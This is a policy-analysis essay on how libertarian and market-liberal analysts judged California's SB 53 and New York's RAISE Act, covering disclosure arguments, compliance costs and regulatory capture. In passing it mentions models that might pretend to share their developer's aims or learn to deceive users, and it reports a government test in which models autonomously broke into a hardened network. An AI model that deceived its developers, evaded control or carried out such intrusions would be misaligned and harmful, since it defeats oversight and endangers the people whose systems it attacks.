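The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, faulted RAISE and praised SB 53. Its commentary *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, published after the legislature passed the bill, mainly objected that the Attorney General would decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". Parts of the commentary describe an older version of the bill, with yearly independent reviews and fines of $5 million to $15 million, and it gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people instead of 100. These errors make the law look more burdensome in some respects and narrower in others, but they do not undermine the main objection, because the passed bill still banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

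The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published after Newsom signed SB 53, takes quite a different tone. It calls the law "a better first step" than SB 1047 and, despite its flaws, a possible model for other states. The foundation worried that the computing threshold would go out of date and that the required reports might become a formality. Its later review of the sixteen technology bills California enacted in 2025, *Examining California's new tech-related laws*, found numerous problems but credited the state with often avoiding "sweeping mandates".

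The foundation opposed RAISE but not disclosure, which was consistent with its commentary on SB 53. In that commentary, it favoured disclosure over technical requirements and approval before release, whereas RAISE as passed let officials go to court over the release itself.

The 2026 rewrite addressed much of this criticism, including the foundation's complaint that New York and California defined frontier models differently. But critics of executive discretion could still object to the new office's power to write rules.

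### Thierer and R Street

Thierer opposed SB 53 while it was still before the legislature. He and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas wrote the R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, first published in the magazine Governing on 28 August 2025. They began with a bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, then named SB 53 among the measures that would regulate "in equally burdensome ways". They objected specifically that nobody could tell who would count as a large developer, because the Attorney General would decide that later. The amendments of 5 September resolved this objection by settling the question in the bill itself.

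Their wider complaint, that California would be making policy for the whole country, applied to any version of the bill. Thierer testified to a House subcommittee on 18 September, after the narrower text had passed. According to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, he outlined options including a general moratorium on state AI rules and a targeted preemption of state rules on frontier models. Either could block a law like SB 53, even if it imposed only light duties.

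But in his article with Frazier, Thierer also asked Congress to set "baseline AI safety standards". Senator Ted Cruz was exploring safe harbours for developers who committed to transparent reporting and auditing, an idea Thierer and Frazier described as promising. A safe harbour would shield these developers from some legal consequences. Participation would be voluntary, unlike compliance with SB 53. Baseline standards would presumably bind everyone, though Thierer and Frazier did not say whether they would include a requirement to publish a safety plan.

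Thierer therefore belongs among those who opposed the law but not disclosure. He was open to disclosure in exchange for legal protection under a federal scheme. It is less clear that he would support a federal disclosure requirement without that protection, especially since in 2024 he had counted reporting and auditing rules among SB 1047's burdens.

One of his colleagues took a less clear position. The R Street Institute's October 2025 column, *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, opened with two paragraphs, largely written by ChatGPT, warning that SB 53's reports could expose trade secrets and that some people think the law punishes paperwork errors instead of harm. The columnist accepted this summary and wanted government to regulate AI "as little as possible", but called most of California's new AI laws manageable for the industry, without saying whether SB 53 was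 one of them. A general wish for less regulation comes close to opposing disclosure mandates as such, but it doesn't establish the columnist's position on SB 53.

| Date | Analyst and institution | Text judged | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 vote | R Street, TechFreedom and Neil Chilson (personally) | RAISE, early text with audits | Opposition; view of disclosure alone not stated | "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", R Street Institute |
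| 11 June 2025 | Will Rinehart, American Enterprise Institute | RAISE, early text with audits | Opposition; view of disclosure alone not stated | "risks turning a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden", Rinehart |
| After 12 June 2025 | Reason Foundation | RAISE as passed, with some details from an older text | Opposition to this law but not to disclosure | "sidelines both the legislature and the public", Reason Foundation |
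| 21 August 2025 | Dean Ball, Foundation for American Innovation | SB 53 with audits; RAISE as passed | Endorsement, with reservations | "worthy of applause", Hyperdimensional |
| 28 August 2025 | Adam Thierer, R Street, with Kevin Frazier, University of Texas | SB 53 with audits | Opposition to this law but not to disclosure | "in equally burdensome ways", R Street Institute |
| Early September 2025 | Dean Ball | SB 53 without audits | Acceptance | "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", Transformer |
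| After 29 September 2025 | Reason Foundation | SB 53 as signed | Endorsement, with reservations | "a better first step", Reason Foundation |
| After 29 September 2025 | Dean Ball | SB 53 as signed | Endorsement of its disclosure duty, as a basis for federal law | "builds off a recently signed California law", Hyperdimensional |

None of these analysts said outright that they would reject every disclosure mandate. Ball and Thierer differed most sharply, taking opposite positions on SB 53 after reviewing much the same text a week apart.

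### What silence can show

Many of SB 1047's critics do not appear in the table, and their earlier opposition does not show what they think of the new laws. Staff of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, for instance, signed the June 2024 letter, but the bill they opposed was much more burdensome than the new laws. Nor does silence in 2025 show that a critic had come to accept them.

When California's Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 53 in April 2025, its staff noted "no timely opposition." The bill did not yet contain any duty to publish or report, so the lack of opponents in April does not show whether anyone opposed disclosure requirements.

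In a list dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named five business groups opposed to SB 53 and four more that would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. No free-market think tank appeared on either side. Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had signed the New York letter against RAISE, were on the list, but R Street, TechFreedom and Chilson were not. Their absence does not show that the think tanks had no objections to the milder bill. The list includes only those who sent the committee a position, and analysts often publish their objections elsewhere. R Street's senior fellow, for example, had attacked SB 53 in print two weeks earlier.

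A database of positions on California bills has the same limitation. CalMatters' *Abundance Institute* draws on testimony and letters to committees, and lists three bills that the institute or its staff opposed. One of them, SB 813, concerned independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that would check developers' safety practices with the government's approval. The list doesn't include SB 53, but it also leaves out SB 1047, even though Chilson had co-signed a letter to the legislature against that bill.

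Companies had another reason to be quiet in public. Transformer reported that the industry was making its case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles, complaining about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Think tanks have less reason to hide their objections, since publishing arguments is much of their work, but they have to choose which bills to write about. Almost 50 AI bills were pending in California that August, and Ball was far more alarmed by laws in Illinois and Nevada restricting the use of AI in mental health care than by SB 53 or RAISE. An analyst who said nothing about SB 53 may have thought other bills were worse.

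## The argument that the public needs to know

Ball and the Reason Foundation did not support disclosure only because it was milder than SB 1047. They also thought that citizens and lawmakers knew too little about frontier AI to make good decisions about it. Ball made this case most fully, in articles, a podcast interview and a draft federal law between October 2024 and February 2026. None of them sets the argument out step by step, but together they supply four premises:

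1. Frontier models pose risks that are plausible enough to merit modest action by government.
2. The companies that build these models know things about the risks that citizens and lawmakers do not.
3. That ignorance produces bad laws as well as missed dangers.
4. Disclosure costs developers little and leaves the design of the model to them.

If all four hold, government should make the leading developers tell the public how they assess and control the risks, and should wait to learn more before telling those developers what to do.

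Supporters of disclosure usually point to the dangers that secrecy can hide. The third premise, that ignorant lawmakers write bad laws, gives people who distrust legislators another reason to support disclosure, because a frightened and ill-informed legislature may restrict something harmless. So someone who presumes against regulation can support a disclosure rule. But a critic could accept this premise, grant that AI companies are secretive, and still reject the conclusion because the paperwork costs too much or the danger is too remote.

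### A proposal from both sides of SB 1047

On 16 October 2024, seventeen days after the veto, Ball published a joint proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported the bill. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and strategy, and left that April after losing hope that the company would handle much more powerful systems responsibly. On *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the proposal, he explained that he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI. His refusal put shares worth millions of dollars at risk, though OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep them. His story supports the second premise, since the agreement would have silenced one of the few outsiders who knew how the company worked.

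In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which also appeared in Time magazine, Ball and Kokotajlo said they still disagreed about SB 1047 but agreed that nobody knew where AI was heading. Some forecasters expected it to matter about as much as the word processor over the next decade, while others expected systems more capable than people. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta were doing the most advanced research and rarely published it. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that a misinformed public might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it should. They also feared that a world-changing system could exist while only its makers and a few senior officials knew about it, which they thought incompatible with republican government.

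They proposed four measures, which could be legal duties or voluntary commitments. Under the first, a lab would announce when one of its models reached a major new capability, as defined in the lab's own safety plan. For example, if the plan set a threshold at which a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the lab would announce the first time a model crossed it, but could keep its training methods secret. The federal AI Safety Institute could even make the announcement without naming the lab.

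The second measure was for labs to publish the document that describes how they want their models to behave, often called a "model spec". With it, users can tell a fault from an intended behaviour, and outsiders can spot mistakes in the intentions. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought people had a democratic right to know what goals the systems around them had been trained to follow. On the podcast, Kokotajlo recalled that instructions hidden from users had led Google's Gemini to produce racially diverse pictures when users did not want them. That was a minor embarrassment, but he worried about hidden instructions in a far more capable system that everybody consulted.

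Third, labs would publish safety cases, written explanations of why a model will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the document. Kokotajlo thought GPT-4 would have needed only a paragraph explaining that the model was too weak to do any of the things people feared. A stronger model would need pages of experiments, for instance to show that it was not pretending to share its developer's aims. He expected public criticism to raise the standard over time. He had argued about these questions with colleagues in the OpenAI cafeteria, and he wanted scientists elsewhere to be able to join in.

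The last measure was whistleblower protection, with the final text of SB 1047 as a starting point. Ball called it essential. If the government does not audit companies, it has to rely on employees to report broken promises.

SB 53, which Newsom signed the following September, covers part of this list. It protects safety staff who report dangers and requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which resemble less detailed safety cases. It does not require a model specification, and before the final vote legislators removed the clause on reporting newly crossed danger thresholds.

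The two men wanted the same information for different purposes. Ball hoped AI companies would largely govern themselves for the next couple of years. He thought almost any rule written during that time could worsen the problem it was meant to solve, whereas better information would improve everyone's incentives. Kokotajlo wanted government to take more decisions away from the companies, and saw transparency as preparation for stronger rules. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, liked the proposal but doubted companies would always comply in good faith, and thought the law should also require third-party testing.

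### The disclosure clauses of Ball's federal bill

A year later Ball turned the idea into legislative language. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, the draft behind the federal proposal he made after Newsom signed SB 53, would impose two disclosure duties. One applies to any company that, together with its affiliates, has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months. The company must publish a safety framework with its danger thresholds, its tests for them, and its criteria for when to stop training or deploying a model. It must also describe who is responsible for these decisions, how it keeps testing separate from product work, and how far outsiders could reproduce its results. Ball did not specify the thresholds. A company could set them too high for any model to reach, but its critics would be able to see that.

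The other duty is to publish a model specification. It applies to developers whose language models are designed mainly for children, and to developers that average at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and have products that minors might foreseeably use. The specification must list the rules no user can override and set out which instructions take priority when they conflict. The developer must keep every earlier version available, with reasons for the changes, and add an annex on how it protects minors and the results of its tests of those protections.

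Ball explained in Hyperdimensional why the two duties have different tests. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to owe the public a model specification, but is unlikely to spend enough on research to owe a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence is the reverse case, because it spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. Ball thought the public had an obvious interest in how such a company was handling the risks. Because SB 53 uses a revenue test, a lab that spent $400 million a year on research for three years and sold nothing would need a safety framework under Ball's draft but not under the California law.

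In other respects the draft requires less than Ball wanted in 2024. It has no whistleblower protections, although he had called them essential to any scheme without government audits, and it does not require a safety case for each model. It counts the first crossing of a danger threshold as a "critical safety incident", but lets each company specify in its own framework whom it will tell and how quickly. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the law, treating violations as unfair or deceptive practices. The draft doesn't explain how the commission would learn of a violation that a company did not disclose.

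Ball supported the fourth premise by noting that most frontier developers already write safety frameworks. He considered disclosure a modest burden for them in return for a three-year pause on several kinds of state AI law. The burden is plausibly small for those companies, but the benefit is also limited, since requiring disclosure adds little where companies already publish the same documents. A mandate would help by making other companies publish and by preventing current publishers from cutting back. Ball said, for example, that many companies wrote model specifications but only OpenAI made its own public.

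### Why the duty should fall on the company

Ball had developed the spending test in earlier work with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argued that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers as organisations and put less weight on particular models or uses. It held that the main task of such a law was arguably to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. It therefore matters who must disclose information, because a law aimed at the wrong target will collect the wrong information.

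Most frontier AI bills cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute, though OpenAI's o1 series had already shown that training compute is a weak guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan added that it is hard to count. A training run may fail and restart from a saved copy, and a model may learn from text that another model generated at considerable expense. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the compute it ever uses might count as training. Two states could settle these questions differently, so that one regulated a model and the other did not.

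Lawmakers could instead write a law that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities. That would avoid the counting, but it would reward companies for not testing for them. A lab that never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon would never discover that the law applied to it.

Some things the public might want to know concern a developer's conduct rather than any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, or might quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent this. It might also combine two models that were harmless separately, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model trained on unpublished biological data. A duty on the company can cover all of these cases.

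It also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Labs constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report on each release has to define how much change makes a release new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that companies report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and again before a decision likely to increase the risk sharply. SB 53 combines the two methods by requiring a framework and quarterly summaries for the company as a whole and release reports for individual models.

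Thierer and many other market-liberal analysts would rather regulate how people use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that if a model acquires a tendency to deceive in training, its user cannot detect it and may be the person deceived. They also disputed that rules on use are less burdensome. Texas legislators had recently considered HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected decisions in areas such as employment. Read literally, the bill might have required an assessment from a business that used a language model to help draft a job advertisement. Such rules can burden every firm that adopts AI, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

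The paper was more cautious about what those companies should have to do. It described a range from disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear power plants receive. Its authors said they might disagree about how far along that range to go, but they agreed that "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind seem prudent and warranted". They also admitted to having no good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. The largest companies' disclosures would then still describe the frontier, but much of the risk would come from the smaller developers.

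### What courts can and cannot do

Ball's case for a light statute also depended on common-law liability, and he changed his mind about it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he wrote that there had been much confusion about liability during the fight over SB 1047, including his own. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he concluded that existing law probably applied to AI and that lawsuits could halt the software industry's growth. He considered shielding companies that met agreed industry standards, but preferred to let developers and their customers divide ordinary risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. Even that plan needed some compulsory transparency, because customers cannot price a risk they know nothing about.

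Ball became more favourable to the courts in August 2025, after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him end his life. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball stressed that OpenAI had yet to give its side, but described the case as "the tort system working as designed". One issue in the case was sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user. Neither SB 1047 nor the pending SB 53 mentioned sycophancy, which Ball took as evidence that legislators and policy researchers are bad at guessing which risks will prove real. He still thought that unchecked liability could crush the industry, and he wanted a statute to guide judges.

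By October he was calling this a change of heart. His draft federal law left ordinary liability in place, adding only that courts should consider how a developer had distributed a model and who had controlled it when the harm occurred. He argued that AI companies were already accountable under the common law, and that new laws to make them accountable were unnecessary for at least the next few years.

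Ball recognised in a later essay for Big Think that this argument does not cover catastrophes. A company that caused a pandemic would owe more than it could pay, so the threat of a larger award would hardly affect its behaviour. Courts also act only after someone has been hurt. In Ball's scheme, disclosure is therefore meant to warn of harms so large that compensation would come too late and fall far short.

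The Raine case exposes a gap in SB 53, though. The boy's parents would have learned nothing about how ChatGPT responded to a teenager in distress from a framework confined to mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. They might have learned something from Ball's model specification, with its annex on minors. If legislators are as bad at choosing risks as Ball believed, they may also ask companies to disclose the wrong things.

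### From documents to knowledge

The Reason Foundation made a similar case for SB 53. It wanted government to base rules on demonstrated risks, and disclosure is one way to demonstrate a risk before it does serious harm. AI researchers have not agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model, so the foundation expected the frameworks and reports to give legislators facts they could use to improve the law. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), who are outside the free-market camp, gave the same reason. Their Carnegie Endowment commentary, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

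But requiring developers to file documents does not guarantee that anybody learns from them. Every quarter, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments, even if nothing has changed. The Reason Foundation warned that these summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" that buries the important findings unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns. Journalists and outside researchers cannot analyse them instead, because the summaries are confidential. The foundation thought that a law that produced only routine filings might push legislators towards heavier measures.

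The foundation also worried that the law would gradually stop collecting information from the right models. It estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. If that pace continued, a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26-operation model after four years with about an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The new model would fall below SB 53's threshold unless the legislature lowered it.

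Ball raised a different doubt in February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He still defended SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act for leaving safeguards to the developers, because he did not believe officials could design good ones. But he compared the laws to a rule requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors, where investors would have no reason to believe the figures. Ball thought private bodies should eventually check whether labs do what they say.

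Verified reports might still be hard to use. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. Two companies could honestly report that their models had passed tests for help with biological weapons, when one had asked its model a few hundred written questions and the other had watched volunteers work in a laboratory. A legislator who compared only the results would learn very little. The companies would still know more than everyone else, so these problems don't refute the second premise, but they do show that a disclosure law can leave much of that gap in place.

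### Is the danger real enough?

This argument assumes that there is a danger worth knowing about. In April 2024, Ball had dismissed the scenarios behind SB 1047 as science fiction. By October 2025, he thought there was enough real-world evidence to say that frontier systems could give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. He did not claim to know when or how far the danger would materialise, but he considered it large enough to justify a modest response. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, a summary of an interview, Wiblin (2025) quotes him calling AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously".

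However, he had said on the podcast with Kokotajlo that some AI risks were overblown, because people and institutions take longer to adopt a technology than forecasters expect. But he said he could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's warnings of catastrophe, because Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had predicted the state of AI in 2024 with remarkable accuracy.

Rinehart wrote in his article against RAISE that the real risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lay in access to the materials, not in AI systems. If that is right, a state would do better to control what people can buy than to ask AI companies for safety plans. The claim is strongest for nuclear weapons, because instructions are of little use to someone who cannot get enriched uranium. It is less certain for biological weapons, since an attacker also needs laboratory skill, and a model might supply some of it. It does not apply to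 cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

Rinehart also argued that training a model to behave well does more to prevent accidents than to stop determined criminals, and that companies were already adding outside filters and monitoring. This is a reasonable objection to a law that holds developers responsible for making the model itself safe, but it is a weak objection to disclosure. If safeguards inside the model often fail, the public has more reason to want to know what the model can do and what other protections are in place.

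The best experimental support for Rinehart's view of biology came in February 2026. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the simplest fear, that a chatbot can turn an amateur into a capable biologist. It also suggests caution about OpenAI's April 2025 warning that its models would soon give novices such help. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack, and about the stronger models released since mid-2025. A trial of this size could also miss a modest effect.

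Evidence on cyberattacks points firmly the other way. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It had tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that was well secured and had no deliberately planted weakness. Both broke in without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

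The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended, so the result does not show that a customer could use the public versions to shut down a power grid. The first premise requires only a plausible risk, however, and a model that can break into a hardened network for less than $200 is good evidence of one. Public knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A legislator relying on the April result would have badly underestimated what models could do by December.

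Neil Chilson, who had signed the letters against SB 1047 and an early version of RAISE, attacked a more extreme claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. His *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the February/March 2026 issue of the libertarian magazine Reason, reviewed a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who make that claim. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Chilson replied that the ability to predict something doesn't imply the ability to steer it. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares, by including steering in the definition, assume what they need to prove, that a very intelligent system will try to reshape the world.

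He added that language models only predict, while the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans are conventional software that people design and understand. The institute's tests make that division hard to maintain, because the models did original security research without human help as they worked their way into the network. His other main argument, which does not depend on that division, is that markets and societies are too complicated for anyone to predict in detail, so even a superintelligence would meet resistance and surprises when it tried to control them. That is a reason to doubt that human extinction is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about an accident or an attack that kills a hundred people, because neither requires control over society.

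In the same review, Chilson named cybersecurity and misuse among the "real risks" that governance should address. He therefore rejected the case for banning advanced AI but not the first premise as Ball used it. The dispute is more relevant to the part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk that covers models evading human control. Someone who agreed with Chilson could cut that part and keep the rest.

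### Disclosure for people who doubt the danger

Someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated could still want companies to publish what they know. If the labs test their models for dangerous abilities and find little, the results are an argument against stricter laws. Anxious legislators would have learned from Kokotajlo's one-paragraph safety case for GPT-4, for example, that the model was too weak to do what they feared. The third premise appeals most to sceptics, because they already believe legislators are acting on bad information.

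This works only if the law brings out reassuring facts as well as alarming ones. SB 53's release reports can do that, because large developers must summarise the results of their risk assessments whatever they show. Incident reports cover only what goes wrong, so a yearly total of incidents, with no figure for how many people used the models safely, might alarm the public more than the facts justified. Doubters therefore have reason to prefer published test results to a system built mainly on incident reports.

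Chilson, however, was not persuaded by SB 53. In *More on SB 53*, published in his newsletter Out of Control shortly before the final votes in September 2025, he agreed that the bill was less onerous than SB 1047 because it did not regulate how companies develop their models. But he thought that the risks were small, that SB 53 would not reduce them much, and that its costs outweighed its benefits "for companies of all sizes". He suggested amendments that would have preserved what he called its transparency goals, so he did not necessarily oppose every disclosure law. Still, his objection went beyond faulty drafting, and further than anything in the letter he had signed against RAISE.

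Chilson and Ball disagree less about how likely a catastrophe is than about what disclosure can achieve. Suppose a law costs the industry $10 million a year. If it is meant to prevent a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage, it must lower the yearly chance of that disaster by one percentage point to justify its cost, which is a lot to expect from published documents. If the disaster is a pandemic costing $1 trillion, a reduction of a thousandth of a percentage point is enough. Ball could accept the law on the second calculation even if he thought a pandemic very unlikely, while Chilson could reject it on either if he thought publishing a safety plan would barely reduce the danger.

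Ball's third premise adds to this calculation a benefit that Chilson's post did not weigh. Chilson described SB 1047's rules on how companies develop their models as vague and impossible to comply with. If published test results led a legislature to drop one bill with such rules, developers could save far more than $10 million, even if the results made nobody safer.

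## Costs, advantage to large firms, and compelled speech

Chilson's verdict on SB 53 depends on how much a disclosure law costs. Two other objections would stand even if it cost very little: that such laws protect the large companies that support them, and that government should not be able to make a company speak.

### What compliance costs

In his June 2025 article on RAISE, Rinehart used several leading language models to estimate, from the bill's text, how many hours a frontier AI company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart described the initial work as a job for one full-time employee, which is about right, since 40 hours a week for 52 weeks is 2,080 hours.

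The table converts these hours into dollars, which he did not do. It assumes a rate of $150 an hour and compares the resulting cost with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

| Estimate | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Share of $500 million | Share if the cost is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, lowest | 1,070 | $160,500 | 0.03% | 0.32% |
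| First year, highest | 2,810 | $421,500 | 0.08% | 0.84% |
| Later years, lowest | 280 | $42,000 | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Later years, highest | 1,600 | $240,000 | 0.05% | 0.48% |

The last column shows what a company would pay if the work took ten times as long as the models predicted, or if every hour cost $1,500 because senior researchers had to do it. The total would still be less than 1 per cent of revenue. RAISE as passed had no revenue test, so it could also have covered a lab with no sales. For a lab that had spent $100 million on computing, the highest first-year estimate would add 0.42 per cent to that spending, or 4.2 per cent if the true cost were ten times higher.

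Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, argued that RAISE would require few changes from most AI companies. For a company that already publishes a safety framework, most of the extra cost comes from checking its documents against the law and keeping better records.

Rinehart's method is a weak way to measure costs, though. He had tested it earlier by comparing language models' estimates for three AI bills with official ones. The two sets were similar for the first year, but the models' estimates were higher for later years, and he concluded that officials might be too optimistic. Neither set measures what companies spent, so the comparison cannot show which is more accurate. Rinehart also took the wide range of estimates for RAISE as evidence that the bill's costs were unpredictable, but the estimates may have varied because they were based on different assumptions.

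His next essay on the subject, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), gives some support to that second explanation. It used the same approach in September, while SB 53 was awaiting its final votes, but it concerns AB 1018, a different California bill that would have regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. Rinehart asked four models to estimate hours but did not specify wage rates. Gemini used $150 to $250 an hour, while Grok used $65 to $70, which did not match its own breakdown of the staff required. Grok's figures also assumed two automated systems per company, so Rinehart adjusted them to one. The ten-year cost estimates ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per company. Some of that spread came from vague wording in the bill, but much of it came from the models.

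Rinehart acknowledged that these were rough estimates, but they still show how much the total cost depends on the number of regulated companies. Most of his figures for AB 1018 fell between $2 million and $6 million per company over a decade, but his totals for the whole economy reached the billions or even low trillions, because the bill could have applied to banks, restaurants and hospitals. California's State Water Board feared that it might cover Excel workbooks. For RAISE, the top of the estimated range is 17,210 hours over ten years, or about $2.6 million per company. Ten companies, the most that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted at the American frontier, would together spend about $26 million. The comparison supports their argument that rules on uses of AI can be the more burdensome kind.

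The RAISE estimate also needs adjusting to fit the laws as enacted. Rinehart gave the models a version that required regular outside audits, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires. But California now requires quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, and New York will require ownership statements and charge large developers for running its new office. These duties would have to be very expensive to change the conclusion that a company with $500 million in revenue can afford the paperwork.

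### Costs that hours leave out

A company's legal exposure could cost more than its paperwork. Suppose its lawyers see a 5 per cent chance each year of a $10 million penalty, the maximum for a first violation under RAISE as passed. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, more than the highest estimate for the first year's work. Under SB 53, where the maximum is $1 million, the same chance has an expected cost of $50,000 a year. The chance should also be lower under SB 53, because a company can check whether it has published a document more easily than it can predict which risks a court will consider unreasonable. So Rinehart's complaint that RAISE had a separate standard of reasonableness was a stronger objection on cost than his estimate of hours.

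The cost of delay is harder to estimate. SB 53 has no waiting period, but a large developer must publish its risk summary by the time it releases a model, and cautious lawyers might hold up the release while they check the summary. If the model would have earned $100 million in its first year, a two-week delay would postpone about $3.8 million of revenue, nine times the highest estimate for a year of compliance work. The company would lose less than that if customers waited, and more if they switched to a competitor.

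The R Street Institute column on SB 53 also mentioned trade secrets and weaknesses that an attacker could use. A detailed account of how a company tests its models might reveal to a rival which abilities the company expects its next model to have. SB 53 lets companies redact such material. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that the state must also leave trade secrets out of its own public reports, and called these provisions a safety valve that might reduce the law's transparency. A company that redacts freely protects itself at little cost, but its readers learn less, so the low estimates of cost are hard to reconcile with the high hopes for public knowledge.

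Rinehart also asked why a company whose safety protocols already worked should have to keep test records for five years. The company may gain nothing from keeping them, but the records benefit people outside it, who could not otherwise find out after an accident whether the protocols had worked. Chilson and Ball disagreed about how much that benefit is worth, and an estimate of hours cannot resolve their disagreement.

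### Whom the rules favour

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators or the rules that regulation serves the industry instead of the public. It is one reason many market-liberal analysts distrust regulation that large companies welcome. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Writing a safety plan takes about the same amount of work at a small company as at a large one, so $421,500 of work would use 4.2 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 million, but only 0.004 per cent for a company with sales of $10 billion. The larger company might accept that cost to gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

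Anthropic is the obvious target for this charge, because it develops frontier models and endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. In its statement, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices it and many other frontier companies already followed. It warned that without a law, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and it welcomed "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". A company that already bears the cost of these practices has an ordinary commercial reason to want its rivals to bear it too.

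However, SB 53 does little to keep out small rivals. The company with $10 million in sales does not need a safety framework, and its other duties are light even if it has trained a frontier model. Anthropic cited this lighter treatment of small companies as one reason it supported the bill. The competitors that must meet all of the law's requirements are other large developers, and Anthropic observed that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own. The law might still help Anthropic against a large company that preferred to publish less.

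A size threshold can discourage growth, since a company takes on new duties when its revenue passes $500 million. The effect should be small here. At the highest estimate of first-year costs, a company could save money by turning away business only if its revenue were within about half a million dollars of the threshold. If the true cost were ten times higher, that range would be about $4 million.

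The charge of favouritism has more force against RAISE as passed. Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, replied to critics that small start-ups were "completely exempt" because the bill covered only developers that spent at least $100 million on computing. The threshold did exempt small start-ups, but it could still cover a young company that spent heavily on computing. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named Safe Superintelligence as a lab without revenue that the bill would probably cover. Such a company might one day challenge the leading developers, and it would have had to pay for compliance with investors' money. The amended act's revenue test removed most of that burden.

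Anthropic also wanted California to go further than SB 53 by requiring more detail about companies' tests and safeguards and by letting regulators update the rules as technology changed. Giving regulators that power creates a greater risk of capture than the bill itself, because a large company can send specialists to every consultation on an agency's rules, while a start-up may not know that the consultation is taking place. SB 53 mostly avoids this risk by leaving changes in its definitions to the legislature. New York's law carries more of it because its new office can write rules and will depend on large developers for its funding, though nobody yet knows how the office will use its powers.

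None of this shows why Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The company may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also expect to gain from the law. Its motives matter in judging how far to trust its account of the risks, but the law's effect on competition depends on who has to comply and how much it costs them.

### The campaign against RAISE

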